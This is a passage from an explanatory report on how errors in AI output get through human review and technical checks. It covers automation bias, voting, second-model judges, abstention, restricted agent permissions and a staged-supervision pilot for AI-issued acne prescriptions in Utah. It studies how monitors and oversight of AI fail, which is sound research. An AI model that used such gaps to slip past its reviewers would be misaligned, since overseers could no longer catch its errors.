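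Those 12 are still a large share of the readings in which a pathologist could have overruled the AI. Without the AI, pathologists would have been right in at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses (the 12 they switched and the 27 that didn't match the wrong advice). They therefore gave up a right answer at least 31% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it. The cases in all three studies required expert judgement, and an absurd error might be easier to resist.

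### What improves review

The best-known remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting the habit of simply accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also reports that three kinds of forcing didn't reduce bias when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

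*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no overall benefit from having clinicians answer before they saw the AI's answer. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

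The trial is a poor test of whether deciding first helps people catch mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the advice and the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it, so following it was usually wise. When the clinician went first, the AI's list was supposed to be independent, but it contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Reviewers who want an independent second opinion are more likely to get one if they keep their own answer out of the prompt.

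Explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking took less effort than solving the task, according to five studies with 731 people summarised in *AI Watchdog*. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for AI answers on 101 radiologists. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The researchers think this is because radiologists could find errors in the reasoning, but their other figures don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched the AI's 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with little or no explanation. With a ranked list of five diagnoses, they matched the AI's wrong first choice 80% of the time.

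Checking an answer against its source is safer on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

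Physicians who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one mostly did so when a citation seemed to support the AI. When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did. The researchers didn't assign these citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, a citation is not enough if the reviewer reads only the passage the AI has chosen. Citations are most useful when the source settles the question outright. For example, a reviewer can read a court decision to check whether a brief misstates its outcome.

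There is less evidence for checklists. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions after having to consider why the AI might be wrong, though the aids that worked best were often the most frustrating to use. A list of specific errors may work better than a general instruction to be careful. When Park and colleagues gave AI checkers a list of error types, the checkers found 79% of missing steps instead of 31%, with no more false alarms. Nobody seems to have tried the same list on people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

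Highlighting doubtful answers has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice was deliberately wrong on three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, and it doesn't show what happens when a wrong answer gets a green light.

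Withholding doubtful AI advice can reduce some errors but increase others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of 259 clinicians, inaccurate AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians left more patients without the treatment they needed, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

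Seeing the system fail makes people check more carefully, at least for a while. Among students in the spacecraft simulation, 20.4% followed the aid's wrong diagnosis if they had never seen it fail, compared with 4.5% if they had seen one earlier failure. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. The effect seems to have faded faster among the people supervising the programming agent. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but one bad experience in training probably won't keep a reviewer alert for months.

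An employer can make sure reviewers see errors regularly by mixing in items with known answers and telling reviewers how they did. Epping and colleagues tested this on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real work in every group, but people missed fewer of them when they made up 50% of the feedback items instead of 20%. Employers could plant errors in AI output in the same way.

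### When checking costs more than doing the task

Review can take longer than doing the work without AI. Let w be the time a person needs to do a task, r the time needed to review the AI's answer, and q the share of answers the reviewer rejects and does again. AI with review saves time only if

r + q × w < w

If a task takes ten minutes and the reviewer redoes 5% of the answers, using the AI saves time only if each review takes less than nine and a half minutes. That is easy to achieve for a long report with a few facts to verify. But most easy items take about as long to check as to do, so using the AI saves no time. For example, checking a count of mugs means counting them again.

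Review might still be worth paying for because it improves accuracy, but improvement gets harder to achieve as models get better. If a model gets 2% of 1,000 easy items wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, 6 of the 20 remain. If the reviewer also wrongly "corrects" 1% of the 980 right answers, that adds about 10 new errors, for a total of 16. At 1.5%, the total is about 21, slightly worse than without review. That rate is plausible, since people got about 9% of the original questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong.

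The aids also take time. In Everett's trial, clinicians who decided first spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. This difference wasn't significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, which is about a third more review for the first system.

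### When a duty of oversight is realistic

Many rules still assume that a responsible person will catch the errors. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, points out that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

People can meet a duty to oversee AI output when they have the time to check it against a source other than the AI. Lawyers can easily meet the American courts' requirement to verify every citation, because the decisions are public, a brief cites a limited number of them, and reading one usually shows whether the brief describes it correctly. A radiologist who must approve an AI-written report can meet the duty by checking it against the scan, but not by only reading the report for anything that sounds wrong.

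Employers have to include time for review in the work schedule, not just in the policy. If checking an item properly takes one minute, a person can review 480 in an eight-hour day without a break. A reviewer who is sent 2,000 has about 14 seconds for each. Reviewers also need to be able to reject an answer without being penalized for slowing things down.

When errors are rare, the employer has to measure how many the reviewers catch, because a long run without complaints could mean that the output is good or that nobody is noticing the mistakes. Planting known errors in the output makes this practical. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 57% and 83%. If natural errors occur in one of every 200 items, getting the same evidence from them would require someone to recheck about 10,000 items, and that person would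 miss some errors too.

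## Which technical checks and limits on use reduce the risk?

Software can take over some of the checking that people do badly. The most dependable method is to have an exact program work out the answer, which is possible for a sum but not for a question about a photograph of coffee mugs. For other tasks, an organisation can compare several answers, pass doubtful questions to a person, or restrict what it uses the model for.

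### Exact tools

A chatbot with a calculator can have an ordinary program do arithmetic instead of producing the digits itself. When a user asks it to add 3913 and 92, the model writes a command such as "3913 + 92" and the program runs it. The result, 4005, is then added to the text that the model continues. Code can also count the letters in a word, regardless of how the word is split into tokens.

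The calculator prevents errors in the calculation but not before or after it. The model may copy 3913 as 3931, choose the wrong operation, or answer without using the calculator. It may also write a different number from the one the calculator returned, just as models in Humanity's First Exam sometimes worked out the right result and then gave another. A developer can prevent that last error by having the software put the calculator's result straight into the answer.

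Calculators and code would probably fix only a minority of the errors in that test, because most came from misread pictures.

Database look-ups have a similar limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access or other tools. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or one that doesn't exist. A database search would immediately expose the non-existent rules, but not a real rule that has nothing to do with the case. The commercial legal tools that gave wrong answers 17–33% of the time did so even though they had searched for sources before answering.

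Programmers test code by running it on inputs whose correct output they know. These tests catch a fault only if one of the inputs triggers it. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, a hundred random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a fault appears only when the input is an empty list, no number of tests will catch it unless one of them uses an empty list.

Proof checkers go further, because a proof covers every case. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Earlier failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid, so a model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries is still useful. This is therefore one of the few settings where pass@k is the right score.

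Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement matches the question they meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers, and someone writes the requirement as "for every input, the numbers in the output never decrease". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that it does. The statement needs a second condition, that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Notation can also mislead people, since Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones and 3 − 5 comes out as 0.

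A proof checker can save experts a lot of time, because a statement is usually much less work to read than its proof. But the checker works only on formal statements, and most everyday questions have no formal version. To state in Lean that a mug in a photograph is steaming, someone would first have to describe the photograph in symbols, which is the step where models go wrong.

### Asking the same model again

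When no exact tool exists, the simplest check is to ask the question several times and take the most common answer. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for a majority of three reviewers also gives the chance that at least two of three answers are right.

| How often the model is right | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 6 | 83% | 93% | 96% |
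| 4 times in 6 | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 times in 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times in 6 | 33% | 26% | 21% |
| 1 time in 6 | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting reduces errors on questions the model usually gets right and increases them on questions it usually gets wrong. (If the wrong answers all differ, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, so the lower rows slightly understate how well voting works.) Of the two imaginary models with 95% accuracy, voting would help only model B, which fails at random. It would cut model B's error rate from 5% to 0.7%, while model A would still fail the same five questions.

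GPT-6.2 Astra is much closer to model A. Most of its mistakes in Humanity's First Exam were on prompts it failed every time, so voting could have removed at most about a tenth of its mistakes. Voting would help weaker models more, because they answered more of the prompts correctly in some runs but not others.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found the same limit when models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Errors for the worst-represented group were about as large with five runs as with one.

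Agreement between runs is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated answers to hard science and mathematics questions, and found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of between 0.61 and 0.85. The paper also cites work arguing that rewording the question between runs doesn't raise the maximum accuracy of majority voting, because the errors stay correlated.

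Each extra run costs as much as another answer, which is usually little compared with the cost of a person's time. The program that counts the votes can also fail, for example by treating "4" and "four mugs" as different answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding votes, however many, cannot bring the whole system's failure rate below that of the counting step.

### Asking a second model

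A different model may succeed on a question that the first one always fails. If each model gets 5% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). In general, if e is the error rate of each model and ρ the correlation between their errors,

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

At a correlation of 1, the models fail exactly the same questions and the second one adds nothing.

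| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Only one model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.92 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The two middle values come from real systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of AI agents that run on the same model. Giving one of the agents a different model lowered the correlation in all six comparisons. Using a model from a different company brought no further benefit, but the test included only one model from the same company and one from another.

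The 0.39 is the average correlation between pairs of models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested a panel of nine. A common way to express such a result is the number of independent votes that a panel of n is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more models at the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same ceiling from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking once the panel is large. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

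Models can also give the same wrong answer to a question, which is worse than giving different wrong answers because comparing them won't reveal the error. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models from different companies on 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. Five questions were answered wrongly more than once, and for each of them, every wrong answer was the same option.

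One of these questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. Half of the ten answers were chromosome 22, the traditional textbook answer, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 is smaller. Another question concerned a woman with a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and three unaffected sons. If she is a carrier, each son had a 1/2 chance of being unaffected, so Bayes' rule gives

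P(carrier) = (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Half of the answers to this question were also wrong, and all of the wrong answers gave the same probability. Neither question is easy for someone without training, but both can be checked exactly. A current database would settle the first, and a few lines of code would settle the second if the model set up the calculation correctly. These tools would therefore have been a better check here than a second model.

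Five questions are too few to generalise from, and Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% for random choice. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

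Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. A second model used to check the first may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, though there will be fewer errors to catch. The study covered models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at this scale on current ones.

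A majority vote can also do worse than the best single model. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one, particularly when they share a misconception. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models made stock-market calls with an error correlation of 0.96, which made their votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

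Having a second model grade the first one's answers has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests checking whether each extra step adds independent evidence or only reprocesses what the system already has. For example, if a photograph is blurred, taking a second one adds more evidence than showing the first to another model.

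### Passing doubtful questions to a person

A system can abstain from questions it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. The share of questions it still answers is its coverage. A stricter rule for accepting answers lowers both the error rate and the coverage.

The genetics results show this trade-off. Suppose a clinic asked each question twice, accepted the answer if both responses agreed, and otherwise gave the question to a specialist. The table shows the results of applying this rule to every possible pair of the ten answers to each question, alongside two alternatives.

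| Rule | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any single answer | 100% | 2.3% |
| Accept if two answers agree | 96.4% | 0.5% |
| Accept only if all ten agree | 88% | None in 88 questions |

A second answer would have exposed 78% of the errors while sending fewer than 4% of the questions to a specialist. This is a good trade-off, and a better one than the shared mistakes on chromosome 22 suggest, although a few of the pairs come from one model answering in two languages, which makes them less independent. If the specialist got a tenth of the difficult questions wrong, the error rate over all questions would still be about 0.9%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* didn't test this arrangement but recommends considering it, and counts the reviewer as another part that can fail.

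Complete agreement among judges is not always reliable. All nine judges on the panel were right about 290 items, and all nine were wrong about 51. If they gave the same wrong label on each of those 51, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. An organisation has to measure how often judges that agree are correct on its own kind of task.

A system can also use a confidence score to choose which questions go to a person, but each further reduction in errors means handing over more of them. In the earlier example of an assessor that predicts a model's mistakes, handing over 11% of the questions cut the error rate from 2% to about 1%. Cutting it to 0.3% would mean handing over about half. Pacchiardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real assessors.

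Abstention is difficult to apply to easy questions because some models, such as OpenAI's, rarely express doubt when they get one wrong. Disagreement between different models is probably a better trigger for abstaining on these questions, though it misses those that all the models get wrong.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that abstaining or escalating should count as success when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That makes sense if someone is available to take over and has time to do the work properly. Otherwise, the system is safe mainly because it leaves the work undone.

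### Choosing the tasks

An organisation can avoid some errors by not using a model for tasks it does badly. To find those tasks, it has to test the model on its own work, with answers in the form it will use. Manrique and colleagues tested the same models on multiple-choice questions and on questions that needed a written answer. The best model chose the right option 90.5% of the time, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. That score isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, so a law firm that relied on the multiple-choice test would probably have picked a good model but greatly overestimated the accuracy of its written answers.

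An organisation can use results by category to decide which tasks to give the model. If the earlier company whose questions are 90% pictures had people handle the pictures, the model's error rate would drop from 8.2% to 1%, but the model would do only a tenth of the work it does now. Gans argues that better information about its own mix of tasks helps an organisation focus on targeted fixes whose value doesn't show up in a public benchmark. This company, for example, might add a second check on pictures only.

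Testing by category takes a lot of questions. A company that spreads 500 test questions evenly over ten categories has 50 in each. If the AI answers all 50 in a category correctly, the rule of three shows only that its error rate there is probably below 6%. Even a good test won't identify scattered errors within a category, so the company needs other protection against those.

One protection is to limit the damage a wrong answer can do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends describing an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but giving the agent as little authority as an untrusted account. The agent can use only the files and tools it needs, its actions are reversible where possible, and a separate program that it can't switch off blocks forbidden actions. An agent without permission to delete a live database can't delete it, even if it badly misreads its instructions.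 These limits reduce the damage from each error but not how often errors happen. With less damage to prevent, fewer checks are worth doing.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines several of these limits. An app from Nolla Health can issue adults a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit, after they fill in a questionnaire and scan their face. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

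Physician supervision of the app loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample of decisions.

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly checks of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians approve each of the first 100 cases, that second-stage reviews happen at least weekly, and that the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says the second stage covers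 about 500 more patients.

The early stages usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones. The table shows the chance of finding at least one wrong prescription, assuming each patient gets one prescription and reviewers recognise every error.

| True rate of wrong prescriptions | Seen in the first 100 patients | Seen in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
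| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If physicians found no wrong prescriptions among 500 patients, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%, which still allows up to 600 in every 100,000. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

ABC News reports that the company needs the state's written approval to enter each new stage and must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. With 100 patients, the agreement target is fairly loose. If it means at least 95 agreements out of 100, an app that physicians disagree with 8% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of meeting it.

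Physicians' agreement with the app also doesn't prove it right, because physicians disagree with each other, and one who sees the app's suggestion first may simply follow it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the 96% applied to 10,000 cases, clinicians would have disagreed with the app in up to 400. The app's safety would depend on how many of those disagreements were due to its mistakes and how serious the mistakes were.

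In the third stage, a sample can measure the error rate but will miss most individual errors. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are wrong. A random 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²). Over nine months the chance rises to 85%, but physicians would probably see only one or two of the 18 wrong prescriptions. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. The app checks on patients weekly and refers those who aren't improving. These measures should catch many of the errors that patients can notice.

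These numbers apply only to the version that the physicians reviewed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting the affected parts after any change to a model, its instructions or its tools. An update after the 500th patient could introduce a new error when physicians were checking the fewest prescriptions.

The choice of acne probably protects patients more than the counts do, because a wrong cream is unlikely to cause serious harm before someone reviews the case. The company can therefore accept discovering some errors afterwards, but the same stages would be reckless for a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.

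In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of one type of drug are weak evidence about another, but it also delays the move to random checks. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* confirmed that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

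The company remains legally responsible for harm from the app's output. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) forbids terms of service that exclude this liability, which gives the company a reason to look for errors that the reviews miss. The agreement runs for twelve months and isn't an endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether the app also needs federal approval as a medical device, a requirement that a state can't waive.

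### The remedies compared

Organisations should often combine these remedies because each removes different errors. Where an exact tool exists, it is the best starting point because it costs little to run and works even when the model's answer gives no sign of uncertainty.

| Remedy | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code | Slips in arithmetic and in counting text | Wrong numbers, wrong operations, misread pictures | Low once in place |
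| Database look-up | Invented sources, outdated facts | Real sources that don't support the answer | Access to a good database |
| Software tests | Faults on the tested inputs | Faults on all other inputs | Writing the tests |
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the question | Expert time to write and read the statement |
| Repeating the question | Occasional errors | Errors the model makes every time | One more run per vote |
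| Second model | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make | A second model, and someone to settle disagreements |
| Abstention and hand-over | Errors that come with a warning sign | Confident errors, and the person's own | People's time, much of it spent on correct answers |
| Restricting tasks by category | Errors in known weak areas | Scattered errors in the permitted tasks | Test questions, and work the model no longer does |
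| Limited permissions | None, but each error does less damage | Errors within the agent's permissions | Slower work, more set-up |
| Supervision in stages | Common errors, found early | Rare errors, and those that reviewers miss | Full review at the start |
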